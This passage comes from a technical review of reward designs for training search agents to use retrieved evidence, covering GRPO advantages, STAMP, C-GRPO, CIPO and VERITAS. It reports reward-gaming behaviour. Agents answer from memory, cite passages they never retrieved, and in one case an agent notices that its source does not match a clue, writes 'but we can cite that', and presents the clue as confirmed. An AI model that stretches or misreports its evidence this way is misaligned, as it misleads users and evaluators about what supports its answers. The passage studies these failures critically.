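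Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the differences between scores are. If every rollout in a group answers from memory, the EALR scores might range only from 0.05 to 0.07. After the division, these trivial differences count as much as the difference between A and B in another group. Guo and colleagues do not report a minimum spread below which the program ignores the scores.

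### A penalty that every rollout shares

Any method that compares rollouts within a group has a blind spot for behaviour that the whole group shares. Liu and colleagues derive this for L, their penalty for citing a real passage that the agent never retrieved. Let r be a rollout's reward before the penalty, and let ℓ be 1 if L fires and 0 if it does not. With a penalty weight λ, the new reward is r − λℓ. The group mean falls by λ times the mean of ℓ, so the difference between a rollout and its group becomes

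(r − mean of r) − λ · (ℓ − mean of ℓ)

If L fires on every rollout, ℓ and its mean are both 1, so the second term is zero. The standard deviation doesn't change, because every reward drops by the same amount. The advantages are therefore the same as they would be without the penalty.

The mean squared effect of the penalty is λ² · p · (1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts on which L fires. It is largest when half the group breaks the rule. With Liu and colleagues' weight of 1.2 and groups of eight, if one rollout breaks the rule, it drops by 1.05 relative to the group mean and each of the others gains 0.15. If seven break it, each of them drops by 0.15 and the remaining one gains 1.05. If all eight break it, the penalty has no effect, so the agent can only start to unlearn the habit once some rollout happens to behave differently.

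The same argument applies to Ma and colleagues' reward. If all eight agents in a group write a "yes" that hardly changes when the program alters the evidence, their R_pt scores are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing about reading from that group. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that this effect explains why their all-or-nothing answer reward did worst, although they did not record the spread of rewards within groups. Mixing different prompts or sampling more rollouts per question would make uniform groups less common. A designer could also subtract the penalty after computing the advantages, so that all eight agents in such a group would still be penalized.

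In Liu and colleagues' own training run, the larger problem was that the penalty L was rarely applied. It appeared in 18 of 58,368 rollouts (about 0.03%), which fell in seven of the 7,296 groups. In two of those seven, its effect on the advantages cancelled exactly, so it changed the update in only five groups, or about one in 1,460.

The derivation can explain at most one of the two cancelled groups. If all eight rollouts had broken the rule in both groups, those groups would contain 16 of the 18 offending rollouts, leaving only two for the other five groups. Liu and colleagues do not give another cause for the cancellations.

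A penalty for a rare violation mostly guards against a habit the agent might develop. It can't teach the agent much about using evidence, because the agent rarely breaks the rule and so rarely gets feedback. Scores such as R_pt and the EALR differ between almost any two rollouts that search, so the algorithm has different scores to compare in most groups.

### Rewards for progress towards the answer

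Some researchers reward individual turns without measuring evidence use. Wang et al. (2026) introduced IGPO in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, partly to help with groups in which all rollouts earn the same outcome reward. A later paper, *A²TGPO* (2026), describes IGPO's reward for a turn as the change in the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The last turn gets the outcome reward instead.

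In rollout A, the model might give "Kelby" a probability of 0.05 after reading the question, 0.10 after reading P2 and 0.90 after reading P7. The two searches earn the increases, 0.05 and 0.80. In rollout B, the model writes in its first turn that Marlow came from Kelby, and the probability rises to 0.85. That turn earns 0.80 for recalling the answer, and the second search earns 0.05 for confirming it.

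The gains in each rollout add up to the final probability minus the initial one, because the intermediate probabilities cancel. This difference is 0.85 for both rollouts, since they start from the same question and end with the model nearly certain of the right answer. IGPO can therefore move credit between turns, but it cannot give A a higher total than B.

The progress reward can penalize an agent for relying on misleading evidence, while the EALR can't. If the agent follows the page about a ferry or believes the passage about Tarnby, the probability of "Kelby" falls and the turn loses reward, even though the EALR would be high. However, computing the progress reward requires the reference answer. The progress reward also gives little credit for evidence that matters but doesn't raise the probability of the answer. Suppose a page shows that the bridge's best-known engineer did not design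 it. The agent changes its next query because of that page, so the EALR is high, but "Kelby" may be no more likely than before.

Wrong rollouts can also earn a good deal of progress reward. *CIGPO* (2026), another method that rewards information gain at each turn, reports an average total gain across 3,972 rollouts of 4.06 for correct answers, 2.10 for wrong ones and 2.97 for rollouts that broke the format. The paper warns that the higher gain for correct answers may reflect easier questions rather than better reading.

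*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which unfinished rollouts to extend and how many times. If recall raises the probability of the answer, it could use more of its budget on rollouts in which the agent relied on memory. The term "information gain" does not always refer to the answer, however. *InfoPO*, a method for agents that ask users to clarify vague requests, is much closer to the EALR because it credits a turn if the user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next.

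### Credit for finding the passage

*STAMP* reports that 83.5% of steps in correct rollouts produced none of the evidence the question required, while 7.0% of steps in incorrect rollouts did produce some. Ordinary GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces the useless steps in correct rollouts and discourages the useful ones in incorrect rollouts. *STAMP* therefore credits the action that first retrieved a supporting cited document.

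Adding a bonus for each useful step to the rollout's reward would not help, because GRPO would merge the bonuses into one number and spread it over the whole rollout. The researchers therefore apply the credit after computing the advantage:

- If the advantage is positive, each step's advantage is multiplied by 1 + credit.
- If it is negative, each step's advantage is multiplied by 1 − credit.

Each training question has a graph of the hidden names and the facts that connect them. A judge decides which cited documents support which parts of the graph. Each supported name or fact is worth 0.03, split equally among the documents that support it, and a step can earn at most 0.10.

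Suppose P2 supports the name Marlow and the fact that she designed the bridge, and P7 supports the name Kelby and the fact that she was born there. Each search in rollout A then gets a credit of 0.06. If A's advantage is +1.22, its searches get +1.29 and its other steps stay at +1.22. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.82, a search that found P2 would get −0.77 if the agent cited P2. No step's advantage changes sign, so the outcome still determines whether the update reinforces a rollout.

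B runs two searches that return the same passages and cites both, so it gets the same credit as A. The table compares how three kinds of turn-level reward respond to particular events. The entries follow from the formulas, assuming each reward works as intended.

| Event | EALR (evidence use) | IGPO (progress) | STAMP (first retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recalls the right answer before searching | none | high | none |
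| A search returns the passage that confirms it | low | low | credit, if cited |
| The agent follows a misleading page | high | negative | none |
| A later search returns a second source that agrees | low | low | a share of the credit, if cited |
| All rollouts in the group are right | still separates them | still separates turns | none |

The last row follows from the multiplication, since an advantage of zero stays zero whatever the credit. The fourth row shows a benefit of STAMP for a designer who wants agents to check their sources, although the second source takes half of the first one's credit and adds nothing to the total.

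The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model with live web search. The agent answered 18.9% of BrowseComp questions correctly with ordinary GRPO and 20.9% with STAMP. Removing the cap on credit lowered the score to 16.3%, worse than giving no credit. Crediting every step that found a supporting document, instead of only the first, gave 19.2%. Applying the credit only to rollouts with a positive advantage gave 20.1%.

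The gain is sensitive to the settings. When the researchers reduced the credit for each name or fact from 0.03 to 0.01, accuracy fell to 17.8%. The method becomes plain GRPO as the credit approaches zero, so accuracy with a smaller credit should be near GRPO's 18.9%. It was more than a point lower, which suggests that differences of one or two points may partly reflect chance.

STAMP does not change the rollout's reward, so designers can combine it with other rewards. It raised the overall score across three benchmarks by 2.6 points with a plain outcome reward and by 2.4 with C-GRPO's citation rubric. C-GRPO alone scored slightly lower than plain GRPO in these experiments (23.6 compared with 24.1), although it had beaten the outcome reward in its developers' own tests. The researchers did not test STAMP with a reward for evidence use. The two would be compatible in principle, since STAMP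 credits the search that found P7 and the evidence-use reward credits an agent whose reasoning depended on it.

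## How trained agents behave differently

The rewards described so far can score rollouts A and B differently, but training with them may not make an agent behave more like A. Researchers have looked for changes in how trained agents choose tools, reason, cite and answer. With few exceptions, they examined finished rollouts rather than altering the evidence and rerunning the agent.

### Which tools the agents call

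Ma and colleagues compared their Proof-of-Use agent with DeepResearcher+, which they trained with the same tools but rewarded only for format and right answers. They counted the tool calls in 1,000 rollouts from each of nine question sets. DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns short snippets, and 3.2% to the browser, which opens a page. The Proof-of-Use agent spread its calls more evenly, and its mix of tools changed with the kind of question.

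They also tracked how evenly the agents spread their calls across tools during training, using an entropy score that is 0 if every call goes to one tool and 1 if all tools get equal shares. If the remaining 2.2% of DeepResearcher+'s calls went to a single third tool, its score would be about 0.22. The baseline's entropy fell steadily over training, while the Proof-of-Use agent's varied a lot at first and then settled at an intermediate value.

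An even spread of tool calls does not show that the agent used what the tools returned, since an agent can pick a biomedical tool for a biomedical question by reading the question alone. The lopsided mix may also be partly sensible, because a snippet often contains the short fact that these questions ask for. However, the baseline gained little from its extra tool. Its F1 averaged 52.6 on the seven general question sets, compared with 53.9 for the two-tool DeepResearcher, and was lower on five sets and higher on the other two.

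The even spread could also come from imitation. Before reinforcement learning, the Proof-of-Use agent learned from GPT-5 rollouts that covered all four kinds of tool, whereas Ma and colleagues trained DeepResearcher+ from scratch. Attributing the spread to the evidence rewards would require comparing the agent's tool mix before and after reinforcement learning.

### An irrelevant tool and a blank result

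A second test comes closer to measuring evidence use. Ma and colleagues gave agents questions in biomedicine, a field outside their training data, and then added an irrelevant tool. An agent that reads its results should notice that this tool is useless and switch to another. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Question set | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher with irrelevant tool | Proof-of-Use | Proof-of-Use with irrelevant tool |
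|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 38.9 | 31.8 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| PQArefEval | 42.1 | 37.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |

The irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's scores by 7.1 and 4.5 points and the Proof-of-Use agent's by 1.7 and 0.4. The Proof-of-Use agent was clearly less distracted, though it had never been rewarded specifically for ignoring bad tools. It may have called the tool, seen that the results were useless and moved on, or it may have read the tool's description in the prompt and never called it. Only the first involves reading evidence. The scores don't show which happened, but the number of calls to the irrelevant tool would.

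The biomedical search tool in this test was only partly new to the agent Ma and colleagues trained, though they present it as one the agents had never seen. The collection, which they built from PubMed, was new, but the GPT-5 rollouts that their agent imitated already included a local search tool of the same type. DeepResearcher+ scored lower than its two-tool counterpart on BioASQ (37.1 against 38.9) but slightly higher on PQArefEval (42.4 against 42.1), although they write that it did consistently worse here.

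In the most direct test, described earlier, the researchers replaced a tool's response with the word "content", but they printed only one example. They could have measured a rate by blanking the results in some of the thousands of rollouts they had already sampled for the tool counts and counting the agents' reactions.

### Rollouts that a judge calls evidence-driven

Guo and colleagues measured reasoning directly. For each rollout on the seven test sets, they identified the passages that support the reference answer. Where a dataset lacked these annotations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted the passages and people checked them. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the rollout was evidence-driven or prior-driven.

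| Rollouts | IGPO | CIPO |
|---|---|---|
| All test rollouts judged evidence-driven | 29.9% | 41.9% |
| Correct rollouts judged evidence-driven | 59.4% | 70.2% |

During training, the prior-driven share of IGPO's rollouts rose while CIPO's fell, and the same happened when they counted only correct rollouts.

IGPO is an unusual baseline here because its progress reward also credits the agent for recalling the answer, which probably encourages prior-driven reasoning. The table therefore does not show how much CIPO improves on an agent trained on answers alone. The ablation in the previous section included such an agent, and it relied on supportive passages far less often than CIPO did.

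The first row also mixes reasoning with accuracy. If we take each 7B agent's average F1 as a rough stand-in for its share of right answers, the two rows imply that the judge called only about 5% of IGPO's wrong rollouts evidence-driven, and about 13% of CIPO's. An agent misled by a page it read has still let evidence determine its answer, so these low rates mean that either such cases are rare or the judge tends to equate using evidence with using good evidence. On the same assumption, CIPO's higher accuracy explains only about 3 points of the 12-point rise in the first row, so most of the rise reflects changes in the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge called evidence-driven.

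The second row avoids much of this problem, but the two agents did not get the same questions right. If CIPO also solved questions that the model could not answer without searching, its evidence-driven share would rise even if it reasoned no differently on the rest. Comparing the agents only on questions that both answered correctly would remove this effect.

The results also depend on how the classification is worded. In the same paper, 60.7% of the 7B agent's rollouts counted as depending on supportive passages, but only 41.9% counted as evidence-driven. The second label is apparently stricter, since it depends on what the rollout *primarily* relied on. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the judge agrees with a person. Even by their figures, about three in ten of CIPO's correct rollouts rely mainly on memory.

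### Two matched training runs

Liu and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison. They trained one agent on R₀ and another on R₀ plus L, a penalty for citing passages the agent never retrieved. The two runs shared a starting checkpoint, random seed, question order and code. Each stopped after the first update that took it past five million generated tokens, which was update 912 for both. They then tested the agents on 256 new questions from each of three sets.

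The table shows the score of the agent trained with the penalty minus the other agent's score, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. For unsupported citations, a negative number is an improvement.

| Question set | Exact match | Citation precision | Unsupported citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +3.52 (0.39 to 6.64) | +2.47 (0.13 to 4.95) | 0.00 (−2.34 to 2.34) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +1.56 (−1.95 to 5.08) | +1.43 (−1.30 to 4.36) | −1.95 (−5.08 to 1.17) |
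| MuSiQue | −0.78 (−3.52 to 1.95) | +2.15 (−0.78 to 5.08) | −3.12 (−6.25 to −0.39) |
| Average | +1.43 (−0.39 to 3.26) | +2.02 (0.46 to 3.56) | −1.69 (−3.39 to −0.13) |

Support recall, the share of the annotated supporting passages that the agent cited, also rose by 1.46 points (0.33 to 2.64). The citation gains were about the same size with four sampled answers per question instead of the single most probable one.

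Liu and colleagues decided in advance that the penalty would count as preserving accuracy only if the lower end of the interval for the change in exact match stayed above −2 points on every question set. HotpotQA passed easily, 2WikiMultiHopQA passed by 0.05 of a point, and MuSiQue failed at −3.52. On MuSiQue, 256 questions were too few to rule out a loss of more than two points, but the result does not show that the penalty hurts accuracy there.

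The penalty did not reduce citations of passages the agent had not retrieved. In 768 single-answer rollouts and 3,072 sampled ones, the agent trained on R₀ never cited such a passage, while the agent trained with the penalty did so seven times. If the seven cases were independent and both agents were equally prone to them, the chance of all seven coming from the agent trained with the penalty would be 1 in 128, but several may come from the same question. Liu and colleagues conclude that they cannot claim a reduction and that there are too few data to show that the rates are equal.

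That leaves the citation gains hard to explain. As the previous section described, the penalty changed the advantages in only five of 7,296 groups. But once a single update differs, the two agents start writing different rollouts, and every later update differs too. A small change early in training could therefore lead to a visible difference, even if the change had nothing to do with citations. The intervals in the table cover the choice of test questions but not this variation between runs, because Liu and colleagues trained each agent once. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether the penalty caused the two-point gain.

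They also applied their laundering edit to the new rollouts and scored the results with R₀. The edit's success rate was lower on the second agent's rollouts, by 2.73 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.34 on MuSiQue, with no clear change on HotpotQA. The second agent's better citations probably explain this, since replacing a good citation lowers the reward more than replacing a poor one.

### Longer searches and fewer shortcuts

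*Chaining the Evidence*, presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, compared agents trained with plain GRPO to agents trained with C-GRPO, which gives right answers extra credit based on a rubric. Both groups started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same 2,234 questions.

Early in training, both agents made fewer tool calls as they learned not to run out of space. The GRPO agent's calls then rose slightly before falling again, while the C-GRPO agent's kept rising. On the Ontario road question described earlier, the GRPO agent stopped after 21 rounds. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds, named the Kingston hospital charity at the start of the chain, and cited a source for each link down to the parkway.

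To measure this more systematically, the researchers used BrowseComp questions that all three 30B agents had answered correctly. Each question implied 10.1 statements on average, and the researchers counted how many of these each response covered.

| Agent | Pages cited | Statements with every name given | Also supported by the cited pages | Also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
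| GRPO | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Comparing the agents only on solved questions is a good design because it keeps differences in accuracy out of the comparison. Training on answers alone made responses less complete than before training, while the rubric reward made them slightly more complete than before training. The C-GRPO agent still connected only about half of the statements to its answer.

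The C-GRPO agent supported more statements than the GRPO agent because it cited more pages. Each cited page supported about 1.5 statements for both agents (5.3 / 3.5 for GRPO and 6.6 / 4.3 for C-GRPO), so readers get more complete evidence, but each citation is no more informative. The scores also come from the same kind of rubric that the C-GRPO agent trained on, so they show that it learned what it was rewarded for, but they aren't independent evidence that it reasons better.

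One published case shows how an agent can stretch its evidence to satisfy such a rubric. The question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy once helped with a novel. The GRPO agent gave up after 37 rounds and guessed American. After 54 rounds, the C-GRPO agent correctly identified the spy as Nadezhda Ulanovskaya and the journalist as Godfrey Blunden, an Australian. One clue said that her husband had blown his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers, but the agent's source said that an old acquaintance had recognised him. In its reasoning, the agent noted the mismatch, wrote "but we can cite that", and moved on. Its final response describes the source accurately but treats the clue as confirmed. The researchers present the case as fully solved through rigorous verification.

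### Open-ended reports

The same agents also wrote research reports for DeepResearch Bench, a set of doctoral-level assignments, although they had trained only on questions with short answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

| Agent | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.81 | 37.51 |
| GRPO | 34.79 | 39.30 |
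| C-GRPO | 37.51 | 41.99 |

C-GRPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points at both model sizes. At 30B, most of the gain came from higher scores for insight (31.66 to 35.87) and comprehensiveness (36.10 to 39.75), which is consistent with the agent having learned to search for longer. OpenAI's deep research agent scored highest in the comparison, at 46.45.

The four grading criteria rate the reports as writing, and none checks whether a cited page supports its sentence. The experiment therefore does not show that C-GRPO's better citations carry over from short answers to long reports. Testing that would require a claim-by-claim audit like the one Onweller and colleagues did on commercial models.

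### Reasoning that takes up the results

VERITAS adds small rewards for faithful reasoning to Search-R1. Xu and colleagues report that, averaged over seven question sets and with both rewards on, it raised information-think faithfulness from 60.8% to 69.3% (a relative gain of around 14%) and think-answer faithfulness from 80.8% to 87.0% (a relative gain of around 7.7%).

The gains varied widely across datasets. With the information-think reward alone, the measure rose from 76.2% to 93.3% on Natural Questions but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Agents improved least where they most needed to combine facts from several passages. The measure is also somewhat unsteady. The same small judge model gave the untreated Search-R1 71.2% on Natural Questions in the diagnosis and 76.2% here. That five-point difference is large relative to the average gain, which is under nine points.

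That judge also supplied the training reward, which could have inflated its marks, but in two of the results the agent improved on a measure it was not trained on. An agent that received only the information-think reward improved its think-answer score from 80.8% to 86.9%, as much as agents trained directly on that score, which uses plain text matching instead of a judge. An agent that received only the think-answer reward improved from 60.8% to 65.2% on the information-think measure.

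The think-answer score also changed unevenly under the information-think reward. It rose from 64.4% to 87.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but fell from 89.8% to 84.4% on TriviaQA and from 90.9% to 86.8% on PopQA, where most questions need one fact. An agent that answers correctly from a single passage may not need to restate the answer in its reasoning first, though Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

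### How accurate the agents are

In these experiments, rewarding agents for using evidence generally did not reduce accuracy, although it easily could have, since it discourages them from giving right answers they already know. The table compares each agent with the most similar agent that its developers trained on answers (and sometimes format), averaging over the developers' own question sets.

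| Method | Model size | Score | Trained on answers | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Use | 7B | F1, seven sets | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| CIPO | 7B | F1, seven sets | 42.9 | 50.4 |
| VERITAS | 7B | exact match, seven sets | 43.1 | 44.7 |
| C-GRPO | 30B | judged accuracy, four sets of web tasks | 37.0 | 43.0 |

Proof-of-Use compares its agent with DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools but no GPT-5 examples to learn from. The missing examples do not explain the Proof-of-Use agent's lead, because a version trained only to imitate GPT-5 averaged 35.5. Reinforcement learning added the other 21.7 points, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the evidence terms from that of the rest of the reward.

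Ma and colleagues overstate the result when they write that their agent consistently outperforms earlier ones, with clear gains in both F1 and judge scores on every question set outside its training data. On F1 it trails the best baseline on three of the seven sets:

| Question set | F1, best baseline | F1, Proof-of-Use | Judge score, best baseline | Judge score, Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
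| HotpotQA | 55.9 | 54.9 | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.2 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 45.4 | 45.5 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 78.4 | 77.6 | 85.0 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 71.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 51.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

The agent rewarded for using evidence leads on the judge score on every test set. Its reward included a judge's score for correctness but no F1 term, so training favored answers a judge would accept over answers that match the reference word for word. The test samples are also small. A judge score near 67% has a margin of error of about four points either way on 512 questions, and about eight on Bamboogle's 125. The lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA is too large to be explained by chance, but the smaller leads and the F1 deficits could be.

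CIPO's average F1 at 7B is 4.7 points higher than that of IGPO, the strongest competing method. But StepSearch, which rewards individual search steps, scores marginally higher than CIPO on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and IGPO scores higher on PopQA.

VERITAS's gain is the smallest and the best tested. Xu and colleagues found it statistically significant across the seven question sets. They also trained the agent three more times with different seeds, and it scored 44.2, 44.6 and 44.5. All three scores are below the 44.7 in their main results, so the typical gain over Search-R1 is closer to 1.3 points than 1.6. They did not retrain Search-R1 with different seeds.

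C-GRPO's advantage over GRPO grew when the agent had a larger token budget. The 30B agent trained with at most 64,000 tokens of text per rollout. It beat GRPO by an average of 2.6 points under that limit and 6.0 points with 128,000 tokens. With the larger budget, GRPO scored 18.9% on BrowseComp, down from 20.5% before reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to learned shortcuts, which work within a tight budget but fail on questions that benefit from longer searches. In the separate experiments behind *STAMP*, however, C-GRPO scored slightly lower than GRPO.

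### Baselines that change between papers

Scores from Proof-of-Use and CIPO can't be compared directly, even though both papers use seven-billion-parameter models, F1 and the same seven question sets. Their shared baseline, Search-R1, shows why. The table puts all the scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Question set | Search-R1 as tested by Ma and colleagues | Proof-of-Use | Search-R1 as tested by Guo and colleagues | CIPO |
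|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 45.4 | 45.5 | 33.1 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA | 71.9 | 77.6 | 44.7 | 72.6 |
| HotpotQA | 55.9 | 54.9 | 45.7 | 52.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 44.6 | 68.3 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 26.7 | 29.0 | 26.5 | 32.2 |
| Bamboogle | 56.5 | 69.5 | 45.0 | 55.2 |
| PopQA | 43.2 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 48.2 |
| Average | 49.2 | 57.2 | 40.2 | 50.4 |

The two papers' scores for Search-R1 on TriviaQA differ by 27 points. Search-R1's average in Ma and colleagues' tests is nearly as high as CIPO's in Guo and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues' lower figures can't describe the original Search-R1 agent, because Jin and colleagues reported 43.1% exact match over these sets, and F1 can't be lower than exact match on the same answers. Guo and colleagues say they gave every method they implemented the same training budget, so their Search-R1 may have had less training. CIPO's lead over it is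 therefore weaker evidence than the same lead over a stronger baseline would be.

Guo and colleagues' main results, which cover twelve methods at both 3B and 7B, also contain an odd regularity. On three datasets, multiplying any method's 7B score by a fixed factor gives its 3B score to three decimal places. The factor is 0.898 for TriviaQA, 0.9805 for Natural Questions and 0.8407 for HotpotQA. The other four datasets nearly fit this pattern, with a few exceptions. The ratios would normally vary much more between agents trained and tested separately, and the paper does not explain the regularity. Until someone reproduces the 3B runs, they should not count as a second confirmation of the 7B result. The controls on which text to hide are compared with CIPO's 3B score of 0.456, so they would also benefit from an independent rerun.

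### Models and tasks

Most of this evidence comes from small Qwen models. Proof-of-Use and VERITAS used Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, CIPO used Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion, and C-GRPO used Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion. Liu and colleagues audited rewards on logs from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three other models, but do not name the base model for their two training runs.

The tasks are also narrow. Apart from C-GRPO's web questions and reports and Ma and colleagues' biomedical sets, the agents answered public questions whose answers are a name, a date or a short phrase, usually within five to ten turns. Xu and colleagues caution that their rewards may work differently in company search or medicine, where evidence takes other forms.

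The effect of an evidence reward could depend on model size in ways these experiments cannot show. A larger model has memorized more facts, so it can answer more of the public questions without reading, and the outcome reward then does less to encourage reading. An evidence reward might therefore be more useful for a larger model, but it might also be harder to apply, since hiding a passage barely changes a model's output if the model has already memorized the facts in it. Testing a large model on facts newer than its training data would help separate the two effects.
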